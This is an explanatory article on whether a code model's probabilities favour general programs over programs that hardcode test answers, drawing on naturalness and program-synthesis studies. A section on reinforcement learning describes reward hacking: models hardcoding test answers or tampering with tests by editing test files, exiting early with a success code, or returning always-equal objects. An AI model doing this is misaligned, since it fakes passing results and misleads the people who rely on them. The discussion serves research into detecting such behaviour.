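# Language-model likelihood as a preference for general code over code fitted to its tests

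## What are a naturalness prior and a test-fitting program?

A language model trained on code assigns a probability to every possible program text. Because it learns from code that people wrote, it tends to assign higher probabilities to ordinary-looking programs than to strange ones. Software researchers call this quality of code "naturalness". A *naturalness prior* is the probability the model assigns to a program before anyone tests it, used as a preference among programs. Some such preference is necessary because tests rarely determine which program is right. A test suite checks a finite list of inputs, and many different programs return the expected answers for any such list, including programs that do nothing sensible on other inputs.

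Take the task of writing a function f that returns the sum of the decimal digits of a non-negative whole number n, with four tests: f(0) = 0, f(7) = 7, f(38) = 11 and f(4096) = 19. Each of these Python functions passes all four:

```python
# general program
def f(n):
    return sum(int(c) for c in str(n))

# dictionary
def f(n):
    return {0: 0, 7: 7, 38: 11, 4096: 19}[n]

# arithmetic formula
def f(n):
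    return n//1000 + n//100%10 + n//10%10 + n%10
```

The general program converts n to text and adds up the characters as digits, which is right for every n. The dictionary stores only the four tested answers, so f(8) stops with an error. The arithmetic formula picks out the thousands, hundreds, tens and units, which is right up to 9,999 and wrong for every larger number. For example, f(10000) returns 10 instead of 1.

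A *general program* computes the intended function on all valid inputs. A *wrong-but-passing program* passes the given tests but fails on some other valid input. A *test-fitting program* is a wrong-but-passing program that passes by storing or special-casing the tests' answers instead of computing the function. The dictionary is a test-fitting program, but the arithmetic formula is not, because it contains none of the tests' answers and a programmer who assumed four-digit inputs could have written it in good faith.

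A test-fitting program can compute some answers and store others. For example, `return 19 if n == 4096 else n//10 + n%10` computes digit sums correctly from 0 to 99 and stores the answer for 4096, the test it would otherwise fail. A table can also be a general program if it covers every valid input, as a dictionary from the seven Roman numeral letters to their values does.

### How a model's probabilities order the programs that pass

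A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as `return`, `(` or part of a longer name. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole program x with tokens t₁ to t_N is the product of these:

$$p(x) = p(t_1)\,p(t_2 \mid t_1)\,p(t_3 \mid t_1 t_2)\cdots p(t_N \mid t_1 \dots t_{N-1})$$

With current models, a prompt usually comes before the first token, and every factor also depends on that prompt. The prior therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. A prompt that lists the four tests may give quite different probabilities from one that only describes the task.

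Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers take logarithms. The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the surprisal of a program is the sum over its tokens:

$$s(x) = -\log p(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. One bit is about 0.69 nats. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and a token with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of ten bits. If one program's surprisal is ten bits lower than another's, the model assigns it 1,024 times the probability.

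Much of the research on code reports an average instead of this sum. *Cross-entropy*, often just called "entropy" in this literature, is the average surprisal per token. *Perplexity* is the exponential of cross-entropy, and *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) describes it as a scale of "how many choices" the model has at each step. The average and the sum can rank programs differently. Suppose a short program has 20 tokens at 2 bits each and a long one has 60 tokens at 1 bit each. The long program looks more natural per token, but its total surprisal is 60 bits, compared with 40 for the short one, so the model gives the short program about a million times the probability.

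The total is what enters Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence. Here the evidence is that a program passed. A program that passes every test had probability 1 of producing that result, and a program that fails any test had probability 0, as long as the tests are deterministic. So the probability after testing is

$$P(x \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(x)\cdot \mathbf{1}[x \text{ passes all tests}]}{\sum_y p(y)\cdot \mathbf{1}[y \text{ passes all tests}]}$$

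where the bracketed term is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all programs y. The denominator is the same for every program. For any two programs that pass, the ratio of their probabilities is therefore exactly what it was before testing. Tests remove programs from the ranking and never reorder the ones that stay.

Suppose a model gives the general program a probability of 2%, the arithmetic formula 0.5% and the dictionary 0.01%, and that everything else it might write fails the tests. After testing, the general program has a probability of about 80%, the formula about 20% and the dictionary 0.4%. The general program is still four times as probable as the formula, as it was before testing. A loop that samples programs from the model and keeps the first one that passes will return each program at these rates, so the rule describes a procedure people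 use as well as an ideal of inference.

Adding the test f(10000) = 1 eliminates both the dictionary and the formula. But a dictionary with a fifth entry passes all five tests, and so does a formula with a term for the ten-thousands digit. For any finite list of tests, there is a table that passes them all, and usually many less obvious wrong programs do too, so something other than the tests has to separate these programs from the general one.

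Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that the prior can do that, so it has to be tested empirically. The number p(x) is the probability that the text x comes next. Using it as the probability that x is the intended program assumes that the programs people write in a given context are mostly the ones that context calls for. This assumption fails where many people make the same mistake.

### Where the idea came from

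The idea of treating programs this way predates today's language models. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) conjectured that the programs people write are mostly simple and repetitive, even though programming languages allow very complicated ones, and that a statistical model could therefore predict them. In their example, almost any programmer who sees `for(i=0;i<10` would expect `;i++){` next.

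They tested the conjecture with n-gram models. An n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, by counting how often each continuation followed those tokens in a training corpus. The corpora were ten Java projects, C code from ten categories of Ubuntu applications, and two standard collections of English text. For each corpus, they trained on 90% of the lines, measured cross-entropy on the other 10%, and averaged over ten such splits. Cross-entropy for English was about 10 bits per token with single-token frequencies and levelled off just under 8 bits with longer contexts. For Java it was far lower, often 3 to 4 bits and in some cases under 2. They pointed out that at 3 to 4 bits, 8 to 16 guesses may well be enough to hit the next token.

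Java code is predictable partly because of each project's own names and habits, not only because Java has a small, rigid grammar. Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one Java project and measured it on the nine others. Every project was more predictable from its own code than from any other project's, which grammar alone cannot explain, since all ten projects share it. They also built a code-suggestion tool on the same model, and about half of its correct suggestions were project-specific tokens rather than Java keywords. The model behind a naturalness prior therefore learns more than syntax, but how natural it rates a piece of code always depends on the body of code used for comparison.

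Syntax still accounts for part of the low numbers. Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, compared token sequences with small graphs extracted from the same programs and found the graphs much more repetitive, so a model of linear text misses some of the regularity in code. A web summary of that work, *Is Code Really More 'Natural' Than English?*, advises tool builders to stop predicting semicolons, which a compiler can fix anyway, and focus on things like library calls. In the digit-sum example, too, the brackets and colons probably add little surprisal in any of the three programs. Most of the difference in surprisal should come from a few tokens that determine what each program does.

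Improbable code differs from what people usually write, so it might contain a mistake. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *On the “Naturalness” of Buggy Code*, first circulated as a preprint in 2015. They collected 7,139 bug-fixing commits (recorded changes to a code base) from ten open-source Java projects, mostly by searching commit messages for words like "bug" and "fix". They checked 300 commits by hand and estimated that the search was 96% accurate. They counted any line that a fix deleted or changed as buggy, then scored every line with an n-gram model trained on the project's other files, plus a cache of patterns from the file being scored.

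Buggy lines averaged 6.21 bits per token and other lines 5.34. With thousands of bugs, the difference is statistically solid, but it is small, at 0.26 standard deviations. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen buggy line would score higher than a randomly chosen other line only about 57% of the time. For fixes that touched a single line, the gap was nearly 2 bits, or 0.61 standard deviations, which raises that figure to about 67%. Ray and colleagues attribute the wider gap to tangled commits, in which a programmer fixes a bug and changes unrelated lines at the same time, so many of the lines in large fixes are mislabeled as buggy. That seems plausible, though one-line fixes made up only 15% of the bugs.

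Lines that resemble existing code tend to score lower, whether or not they are correct, as two bugs in the networking library Netty show. In one, a programmer had called `setSuccess` where the file elsewhere used `trySuccess`. The wrong line scored 5.96 bits and the corrected one 1.34. In the other, an error message about the maximum header size printed the variable `maxChunkSize`, because somebody had copied the line from another check and forgotten to change the name. The wrong line scored only 2.70 bits because the code already contained a nearly identical line, and the correction raised the score to 8.45. Bugs that survived longer also tended to look more ordinary. Lines that programmers fixed within nine months of writing them had clearly higher entropy than lines that stayed broken for longer.

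A line's entropy also depends on what kind of statement it is. Loop headers are repetitive and have low entropy, yet they contain bugs more often than import lines, which have high entropy. Ray and colleagues therefore compared each line only with others of its own syntactic type and weighted the types by their past bug rates. The resulting ranking helped find about as many bugs for the same inspection effort as PMD and FindBugs, two popular rule-based checkers. They suggested that automated repair tools might use entropy to guide their search for fixes, and others have since pursued this idea.

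They also reported that entropy drops by about 0.7 bits on average when a bug is fixed, but the evidence for this drop is weaker. In bug collections that exclude the unrelated changes in each fixing commit, buggy lines are still often less natural than clean ones, but the repaired lines are on average about as unnatural as the lines they replaced. This suggests that bugs tend to occur in unusual places in the code, which remain unusual after the repair. A naturalness prior has to choose between a right and a wrong version of the same program. The comparison before and after a fix is closer to that task, and it supports the prior less than the main result does.

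The bugs in these repositories also differ from test-fitting because most are slips by people who were trying to write the intended function. The arithmetic formula resembles such a slip but the dictionary does not, so low scores for accidental bugs are only indirect evidence about how a model would score the dictionary.

Hindle and colleagues noted that a three-token n-gram model with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens has a trillion coefficients to estimate. Such a model needs statistical smoothing to avoid giving zero probability to sequences missing from the training corpus. Its short window is the more serious problem here. A model that conditions on only the preceding two or three tokens gives the dictionary's last entry the same probability whether a comment at the top asks for a digit sum or something else. Lanchantin and Gao (2018), in *Exploring the Naturalness of Buggy Code with Recurrent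 Neural Networks*, noted more generally that the end of a function depends heavily on its beginning, which may be 200 tokens back. *Dependency-Aware Code Naturalness* (2024) similarly criticizes scoring lines one at a time, because this ignores how one line depends on another.

Longer context alone did not make naturalness a good bug detector. Lanchantin and Gao trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward along the whole sequence. On the single project they tested, it separated buggy from clean lines only slightly better than an n-gram model. *CODEBERT-NT* (Khanfir, Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) used CodeBERT, a neural network that Microsoft trained on code from millions of GitHub projects. The researchers hid one token at a time and recorded the network's confidence in its best guess for the gap. They tested this on 2,253 buggy versions of 40 Java projects. When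 they ranked lines from lowest to highest confidence, the first buggy line appeared earlier than in a random order, by about 11% of the list on average. N-gram models trained on each project's own code did about as well.

Later models write code far better than CodeBERT, but the code they rate as probable can still be wrong. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested several models by having them complete lines of code where programmers had historically made a mistake. Averaged over the models, the ratio of correct to buggy completions was 1.01 to 1. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, wrote a correct line 32% of the time and a buggy one 34% of the time, and most of its buggy lines were identical to the historical bug. These cases are deliberately hard, so the ratio does not carry over to ordinary code, but they are also where a good prior would be most useful.

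### Training on test results, and tampering with tests

These models acquire their probabilities in stages. *Pretraining* adjusts a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text and code, which lowers the average surprisal of what people have written. The result is a *base model*. Developers usually tune it to follow instructions, and many then use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). In RLVR, the model generates answers, a program such as a test suite checks them and computes a reward, and training makes rewarded answers more probable. Some developers add a KL penalty, a term with weight β that grows as the model diverges from a fixed *reference model*. The reference model is usually a copy of the model from the start of reinforcement learning, so the penalty keeps the model close to the preferences it had after instruction tuning, which may differ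 from the base model's.

If the reward is 1 for passing all four digit-sum tests and 0 otherwise, the general program, the dictionary and the arithmetic formula all get 1. The pass-or-fail term in Bayes' rule has the same form and also gives every passing program the same value. Bayes' rule preserves the ratios between those programs' probabilities, but repeated updates to a neural network are not guaranteed to.

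A model under this kind of training can also earn the reward with code that doesn't return the right answers even on the tested inputs. In *test tampering*, the model gets a pass by changing or bypassing the tests. It might edit the test file, end the test process early with a success code, or return an object whose equality check always returns true. "Reward hacking" usually means earning reward without doing the intended task. The term covers both tampering and test-fitting, so a reported rate of reward hacking may mix the two.

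Test-fitting and tampering differ because they break different parts of the argument. The dictionary does return 0, 7, 11 and 19, so it really passes the tests, and only the prior can rank it below the general program. A program that tampers with the testing produces a false pass, so the evidence is wrong. The two also require different defences. A read-only test file prevents edits to the tests but doesn't stop the model from writing a dictionary. A few extra tests that the model never had access to will expose the dictionary, but they won't catch a program that shuts down the test run and reports success.

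## Why would a language model find general code more probable than a list of special cases?

The usual argument is that a dictionary of test answers contains numbers nobody could guess from the surrounding code, while a general program consists mostly of phrases that occur thousands of times in the training data. Surprisal adds up over tokens, so the numbers should make the dictionary improbable. The digit-sum example is small enough to check by hand, and it shows that the argument holds when the prompt omits the tests but is much weaker when the prompt includes them.

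### The cost of each token

The dictionary `{0: 0, 7: 7, 38: 11, 4096: 19}` contains 14 digits. A model with no information about these digits would give each a probability of 1/10, which is a surprisal of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The total surprisal would be about 32 nats (46 bits). Reading the digits in groups of three wouldn't change this estimate, because one of 1,000 equally likely groups has a surprisal of ln 1000, exactly three times ln 10.

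The probabilities given here for the other tokens are illustrative, not measured. Both programs start with `def f(n):` and `return`, so the comparison starts after those. If each name, bracket and symbol counts as one token, the general program has 14 tokens left. Suppose the model gives `sum` a probability of 0.3, `int` 0.5, the first `c` 0.3, `str` 0.6, and each of the other ten 0.95. In the dictionary, suppose the opening brace has a probability of 0.01, because a digit-sum function rarely starts with a table, and each of the other 11 non-digit tokens has 0.95. If the tests are in the prompt, the model can copy the digits instead of guessing them, so suppose each digit has a probability of 0.95.

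| Surprisal in nats (illustrative) | General program | Dictionary, tests not in prompt | Dictionary, tests in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that choose the approach | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Digits | none | 32.2 | 0.7 |
| Remaining tokens | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 4.1 | 37.4 | 5.9 |

The general program is about 300 trillion times as probable as the dictionary when the prompt omits the tests, but only about six times as probable when it includes them. With the tests included, almost all of the dictionary's improbability comes from its opening brace, which has a probability of 1%. If that probability were 6%, the two programs would be about equally probable. So once the tests are in the prompt, the preference for general code depends mostly on how often the model starts a table in this kind of context.

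These totals somewhat understate how probable the general program is, because they are for one exact text. The same function with `d` in place of `c` is a different text that behaves identically, and the probability of getting a general program is the sum over all such texts. Much of a model's uncertainty is about names. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023), which proposes a watermark for generated code that alters only the tokens a model is unsure about, reports the types of those tokens in solutions to HumanEval, a standard set of 164 Python problems. Raising the threshold for "unsure" increased the share of identifier names among these tokens from 26% to 63%, and the share of keywords, which usually control the program's flow, from 12% to 20%. A dictionary also has equivalent texts, since its four entries can appear in 24 orders, but a model that copies from the prompt will mostly keep the order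 of the tests.

The figure of 32 nats is also somewhat high. If the prompt describes the task, a capable model can work out 38 from 11, so only the eight digits of the inputs are hard to guess, at about 18 nats. 4096 is also easier to guess than 4095 or 4097, because it is a power of two and programmers write it far more often. Even so, 18 nats is a factor of more than 60 million in probability, so a model that doesn't know which inputs the tests use is very unlikely to write a table that passes them.

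### Copying from the prompt

In reinforcement learning on code, the prompt often includes some of the tests, and an agent that opens the test file brings the tests into its context. The right-hand column of the table therefore matters most for training.

Most current language models are transformers, which use a component called attention to draw on any earlier token when making a prediction. One useful pattern for attention to learn is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, look at what followed it, and make that continuation more probable. Interpretability researchers call the parts of a model that do this induction heads. Suppose the prompt contains `assert f(4096) == 19` and the model has written `{0: 0, 7: 7, 38: 11,` so far. The entries follow the order of the tests, so the next input is probably 4096. After `4096:` the model has to skip the `) ==` that separates input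 from answer in the prompt, but it can follow the pattern of the three finished entries.

There is good evidence that code contains a lot of local repetition that a model can use. In *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019) rewrote Java expressions without changing their meaning, for example by turning `a * b` into `b * a`, and compared the surprisal of the two versions. For arithmetic swaps like this one, an n-gram model found the original 1.68 times as probable as the rewrite. When they added a cache of nearby code, the original became 8 times as probable. In Python, where they tested only swaps around comparison operators, the cache didn't help. Some designers have built copying into the model itself. *Corrigendum and Supplement to "Improve Language Modelling for Code Completion"* (2020) concerns REP, a completion model designed to learn token repetition.

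Models also copy mistakes. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier evaluation of 100,000 Python function completions from CodeGen models, in which errors in the prompt often carried over into the completion.

These studies measure how often models copy names, habits and errors, not test answers, so the 0.95 in the table is a guess, and probably too low for current models. At 0.95 per token, a model would reproduce a 200-token passage without a mistake about once in 28,000 attempts, yet coding assistants routinely reproduce longer passages when they edit a file. At 0.999 per digit, the 14 digits would have a total negative log-probability of 0.014 nats.

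The same reasoning shows what happens as the number of tests grows. The general program has a fixed cost, while a table for N tests costs roughly

$$s_{\text{table}}(N) \approx c + bN$$

where c is the cost of committing to a table and b is the cost of one more entry. With the illustrative numbers above, c is about 5 nats. When the tests are hidden, b is about 8 nats, so two tests are enough to put the general program more than 10 nats ahead, a factor of 22,000. When the tests are in the prompt, b is only about 0.3 nats, and the same lead takes more than 30 tests. If the model predicts every digit and punctuation mark in the table with a probability of 0.999, it takes about 1,700. More tests in the prompt do favour general code, but far more weakly than tests the model can't read.

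### Repeated branches

Special cases can also take the form of a chain of conditions:

```python
def f(n):
    if n == 0: return 0
    if n == 7: return 7
    if n == 38: return 11
    if n == 4096: return 19
```

The first branch is common in code people write, because many functions handle zero separately. The second is stranger, since 7 has no obvious need for special treatment. By the third, the context contains a template with two gaps, and the most natural continuation is to fill it in again. Suppose, for illustration, that each branch has five tokens besides its numbers, and that each of these tokens has a probability of 0.5 in the first branch, 0.8 in the second and 0.97 after that. Their total negative log-probability is then 3.5 nats in the first branch, 1.1 in the second and 0.15 in each later one. The numbers add to these totals, but very little if the model copies them.

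So the oddness of the program as a whole doesn't make its later lines improbable. A programmer who reads a hundred branches like these will find the hundredth at least as objectionable as the third, but to a language model, another branch is likely after the first 99. The evidence against the chain is concentrated in the first few tokens that depart from ordinary code, and those tokens are counted only once in the total.

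A model can also special-case just one test and use general code for the rest. The mixed program from the running example, `return 19 if n == 4096 else n//10 + n%10`, copies only six digits from the tests. Most of its improbability again comes from the decision to make an exception. A model may be more likely to fit the tests this way than with the full dictionary, because once it has written nearly correct code, it can pass the last failing test by adding one condition.

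### What numbers cost in real code

Cooper and Scholak (2024), in *Perplexed*, measured the surprisal of literals. They ran SantaCoder, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 49,325 Python files from GitHub whose licence should have kept them out of its training data, and sorted the tokens by syntactic role. In the arguments of calls to methods from outside the project, average surprisal was 1.14 for string tokens, 0.88 for floating-point numbers, 0.51 for integers and 0.20 for identifiers. The units are presumably nats, since they used PyTorch, whose cross-entropy function uses natural logarithms.

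Literals are harder to predict than names here, which the argument depends on. An integer token has about two and a half times the loss of an identifier token, and a string token has nearly six times. This suggests that a table of text answers would be harder to guess than a table of numbers. But an integer token's loss of 0.51 nats is far below the 2.3 nats of an unpredictable digit, so 14 digit tokens would total about 7 nats rather than 32.

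However, the standard deviation for these integers was 1.03, twice the mean, so many of the tokens must be easy to predict and some much harder. Arguments are often conventional values such as 0, 1 or 10, while people who write tests usually pick varied inputs. The ease of predicting identifiers is also consistent with copying, because a variable in an argument list has nearly always appeared earlier in the file.

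Results from an older model, CugLM, suggest the opposite. *Multi-task Learning based Pre-trained Language Model for Code Completion* (2020) reports that CugLM correctly predicted 72.6% of numerals but only 48.5% of identifiers in Java, and 89.4% of numerals but only 39.3% of identifiers in TypeScript. The two results may be compatible. Cooper and Scholak looked at names that are mostly already in scope, and they counted fragments of names separately, so the end of a long name is often easy to predict. CugLM's identifiers presumably include many new ones. Either way, a token is not reliably hard to predict just because it is a number. The argument depends on the numbers being arbitrary, and arbitrary numbers are relatively rare in ordinary code.

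Other measurements support the idea that a few tokens dominate the total. Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026), in *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 50 Java methods and found that perplexity was very unevenly distributed over tokens. Conditions and loops produced extreme spikes, but so did literals, type names and separators. A comma in a list can be hard to predict because it determines whether the list continues.

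The size of these numbers depends on the model. Kotti and colleagues measured code perplexity with 18 models on 2,254 files from 881 GitHub projects. For a given model, languages ranked in roughly the same order across different bodies of code, with Java low and shell scripts high, but the perplexities themselves changed with the model. SantaCoder's 0.51 nats comes from a small, old model, and a current one would probably assign the same integers higher probability.

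Some older code models provide no evidence on this question because their designers removed the numbers from the code. *Modeling Vocabulary for Big Code Machine Learning* (2019) lists replacing all literals of a given type with a placeholder as a standard option. In one experiment, Casalnuovo and colleagues kept 1, 2 and 3 and replaced larger numbers with a label for their type. A model like that receives the same input for a table with the right answers and one with different large numbers.

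### Special cases that people write on purpose

If the preference against a table depends on how often the model starts one, it matters how common tables are in its training code. CugLM's evaluation data gives a rough idea, since numerals made up 0.62% of the tokens it had to complete in Java and 1.22% in TypeScript. In the digit-sum dictionary, 8 of the 20 tokens after `return` are numbers. Code with such a high share of numbers must be a small part of ordinary Java or TypeScript, although a very large corpus still contains many examples.

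Most of these examples are probably good code. A table is the normal way to store facts that no formula gives, such as the number of days in each month or the meaning of each HTTP status code. Programmers also replace calculations with tables to save time, as in checksum routines, which often use 256 precomputed values, one for each possible byte. When a programming contest has strict time limits, contestants sometimes compute the answers on their own machines and submit the list. Like the table of Roman numerals, all of these can be general programs.

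Single exceptions are even more common. Recursive functions need a base case, division needs a check for zero, and tax software has to implement the exceptions in the law. A model that gave `if n == 0: return 0` a low probability would predict human code poorly.

Some human code is also fitted to its tests. In test-driven development, where programmers write each test before the code, some start by returning the constant the test expects and replace it with a calculation when a second test fails. Stubs, which stand in for a database or a web service during testing, return fixed answers by design. Students can submit hardcoded outputs to an automatic grader. Much of this code never reaches a public repository, and stubs usually have names or file locations that make their purpose clear.

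The context should therefore help a lot in distinguishing good tables from bad ones. A list of numbers is likely after the name `days_in_month` but not after `digit_sum`. Documentation comments in Python often give a few example inputs and outputs just above the code. The function that follows nearly always computes its result instead of returning the examples, because its author wanted a function that works. Training on files like this should teach a model not to start a table after a list of examples, even though the entries would be easy to predict from them. This is the best reason to expect some preference for general code when the tests are in the prompt. The strength of that preference depends on the prompt and the model, and counting tokens can't determine it.

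### Likelihood and program length

An older argument for general programs doesn't need a language model. Under the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, the best explanation of some data is the one with the shortest total description of the explanation and the data together. The simplest version for programs counts tokens. A dictionary for N tests has 4N + 4 tokens after `return`, while the general program has 14, so the general program is shorter when there are three or more tests.

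Veldhuizen (2007), in *Parsimony Principles for Software Components and Metalanguages*, used this idea to decide how general a software component should be. He wrote four C++ functions that add up the elements of an array. The first handled a single number type, the second handled any number type, the third also handled other data structures, and the fourth allowed any operation in place of addition. He then counted the tokens needed to write each function and apply it to arrays of three number types. The totals were 123, 106, 108 and 177. The second function needed the fewest, which matches what he thought many experienced programmers would choose. With only one or two number types, the most specific function would be shorter, assuming that each use of the second function takes the same number of tokens.

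Counting tokens has an advantage over likelihood, in that a copied number counts as much as an invented one. Putting the tests in the prompt makes the dictionary more probable but not shorter. Its disadvantage is that the shortest program is often one that nobody would want. In code golf, programmers compete to solve a task in as little code as possible. A golfed digit sum might be

```python
f=lambda n:n and n%10+f(n//10)
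```

which returns 0 if n is 0 and otherwise adds the last digit to the digit sum of the rest. It works for numbers of up to nearly a thousand digits, where Python's limit on nested calls stops it. It has 17 tokens, compared with 21 for the whole general program. A language model would presumably give it a lower probability, because few people use `and` to choose between two numbers. Long text can be cheap for the same reason. One of the tokens that SantaCoder predicted best in Cooper and Scholak's data was `CONDITIONS`, which they traced to the copyright notices at the top of files. A notice like that adds many tokens to a program and hardly any surprisal.

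The rewriting experiment by Casalnuovo and colleagues shows the difference more directly. Swapping `a * b` for `b * a` doesn't change the length, but the models preferred what the programmer had written. Removing unnecessary parentheses makes code shorter, yet their basic n-gram model had no significant preference for either version, and a recurrent network preferred the longer original by about half a bit. In one line with a rarely used bit-shift operator, removing one pair of parentheses raised the surprisal of the tokens that appear in both versions by 11.3 bits on average.

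A preference for short descriptions can also favour programs that are too specific. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (Wong, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example involving DreamCoder, a system that looks for reusable functions by compressing the programs it has already found. Its prior multiplies one probability for each component of a program, so longer programs are less probable. DreamCoder might turn a program for a hexagon into a function that draws polygons with any number of sides, all of length 3. A programmer would probably make the side length a parameter too, but the extra parameter makes the function longer, and compression may penalize that. Like a stored test answer, the built-in 3 fits the examples and limits the program to them. To address this, the paper adds English descriptions, such as "large six gon", because people tend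 to have names for concepts worth generalizing. A model trained on human code gets some of this information from the names programmers choose.

### Librarian

Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, put likelihood to practical use. Their system, Librarian, takes a collection of programs, writes a library of functions they can share, and rewrites each program to use it. They wanted the result to be simple, and considered counting tokens, but pointed to golf in the programming language Perl as a warning against it. Instead they minimized

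$$\ell = -\log p(L) - \sum_n \log p(x_n' \mid L)$$

where L is the library, x′ₙ is the nth rewritten program, and p is the probability under a language model. If any rewritten program passes a smaller share of its tests than the original did, the score is infinite. The second term measures each program with the library in front of it, so a call to a library function is cheap because the model can copy the name. Copying helps general code here, since a function that several programs share is costly only once.

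Veldhuizen chose tokens over bits because he worried that measuring code in bits would reward cryptic brevity. Kovačič and colleagues rejected tokens in favour of log-probability for nearly the same reason. Log-probability under a model of human code can also be expressed in bits, but cryptic code takes more of them.

In the main experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini proposed eight versions for each group of three programs, and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a smaller open model, scored them. Over ten collections of contest problems, total surprisal fell to 0.53 of the original and the token count to 0.66. Surprisal per token therefore fell by about a fifth, so the new code was more predictable as well as shorter. Part of this is due to selection, because Librarian picked the versions with the lowest surprisal. The new programs passed 90.7% of their tests, about 6 percentage points more than the originals.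 The libraries were less general than one might hope, as 38% of their functions had only one use.

The team also ran the system on six collections with three objectives: surprisal, token count, and cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure of the number of paths through a program. Minimizing surprisal also reduced the other two, but minimizing either of them did not reduce surprisal.

Whether the libraries helped with new problems is more relevant to generality. Kovačič and colleagues added sampling and selection by surprisal to REGAL, an earlier system for learning libraries, and tested it on held-out tasks with GPT-3.5. The success rate rose from 49.3% to 69.9% on simple drawing tasks and from 90.2% to 94.7% on date manipulation. This is encouraging, but the new version also generated five candidates to choose from, so the gain can't be credited to the scoring alone.

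Four people compared pairs of refactorings for 19 contest problems without knowing the scores. They were asked to care most about whether the extracted functions were reusable and not too specific. Surprisal matched their choices best, and token count was also a reasonable guide. However, all four judges had co-written the paper, and the pairs were chosen to include the refactorings with the highest and lowest perplexity, which favours surprisal over token count.

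Larger studies have found weaker agreement between human preference and model scores. Casalnuovo and colleagues asked 60 online workers with Java experience to choose between equivalent lines, using the rewrites that changed the model's score most. The workers agreed with the model 61.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rong and colleagues examined 171 accepted code changes that reviewers had suggested to make a method easier to understand. The older version had the higher perplexity only 47.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. These studies were about preference and understanding rather than generality, so they don't contradict the Librarian result. They are, however, a reason not to treat low surprisal as a general measure of good code.

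Librarian's candidates were also all attempts at proper code, so the study doesn't test whether likelihood can reject a program that stores test answers. Its scoring method suggests a way to try. The formula conditions on the library but not on the tests, so the tests couldn't make stored answers more probable. A developer could likewise generate programs with the tests in the prompt, then score them under a prompt that omits the tests. In the illustrative accounting, that raises the dictionary from 5.9 nats back to 37.4. It would do little to penalize the arithmetic formula. Although the formula contains 15 digits, one more than the dictionary, they all belong to powers of ten, which a model can predict without seeing the tests.

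## Given only examples, does a language model's prior pick the intended program?

In *programming by example*, a user gives a system some inputs with their outputs, and the system writes a program that fits them. The best-known example is FlashFill in Microsoft Excel, which completes a column after the user types the first few cells. Nobody describes the task in words, so when several programs fit the examples, the system has to choose among them by its own preference, which for a language model is its prior. Ordinary code generation tests the prior less directly, because a phrase like "sum of the digits" in the prompt already points to the right program. But in programming by example, the prompt has to include the examples, so a model can copy their outputs into its code.

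### Choosing among programs that fit

Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, found that pretrained models were poor at programming by example. They then fine-tuned DeepSeekCoder, an open model for code, on thousands of synthetic programs paired with inputs and outputs. The fine-tuned model takes the examples as Python assertions and writes many programs, and the system returns a random one of those that pass every example. A passing program's chance of being returned is therefore roughly proportional to the probability the model gives it.

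On a set of text-editing problems, the larger of two fine-tuned models wrote at least one correct program for 88% of the problems, and the system returned a correct program for 82%. For the other 6%, the model had written a correct program, but the system randomly chose a wrong one that also passed the given examples. So when a correct program was available, the system returned one about 93% of the time. This is a good result for the prior, but it is probably somewhat inflated, because some problems came with so few examples that only one was left to check the answer, and a wrong program can easily pass a single check.

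The fine-tuning data also resembled the test problems. When Li and Ellis built the data from an easier collection instead, the smaller model's accuracy on these problems fell from 76% to 59%. That drop includes problems where the model found no correct program, so it doesn't measure how much worse the model became at choosing the intended program from among its candidates.

In one example, the general program is a lookup table. Given pairs such as "NY" and "New York", the model wrote a dictionary of US states that includes Alabama, which is not among the three pairs printed in the paper. It could do this because it knew the names of the states, which it couldn't have learned from the examples alone.

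Li and Ellis also tested what makes a problem hard for the model, measured by how many samples it needs to solve it. The length of the correct program predicted difficulty poorly, as did its surprisal under the distribution that generated the training programs, which doesn't take the examples into account. Its surprisal given the examples predicted difficulty better, so the fine-tuned model doesn't just write common programs until one happens to pass. However, these results only concern finding the correct program, and a program can be hard to find and still be more probable than every wrong program that passes.

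*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark of 1,114 Python functions from three collections of coding problems. Most come from APPS, which includes competition-level exercises. A model starts with ten examples of a hidden function's behaviour and can request outputs for inputs it chooses, up to 30 examples in total. It can twice submit a program to a checker, which searches for an input on which the program and the hidden function differ. Of 18 models from 2025 or earlier, OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest success rate, 52.7%.

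Every function in that test was named `solution`. In another version that gave the real names, such as `is_palindrome`, all 18 models scored 5 to 13 percentage points higher. A name doesn't rule out any program that fits the examples, so it must help by changing the probabilities the model assigns to programs and the queries it makes. Without the name, the models' preferences were evidently often wrong or too weak.

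### A Bayesian search for the hidden function

Chan and Cotterell (2026) use the same functions in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, but replace the model's own judgement with Bayes' rule. They show a model one or ten seed examples, sample programs from it, and ask for further outputs until one behaviour is ahead of the others. Like a test, each answer eliminates programs without changing the order of the rest.

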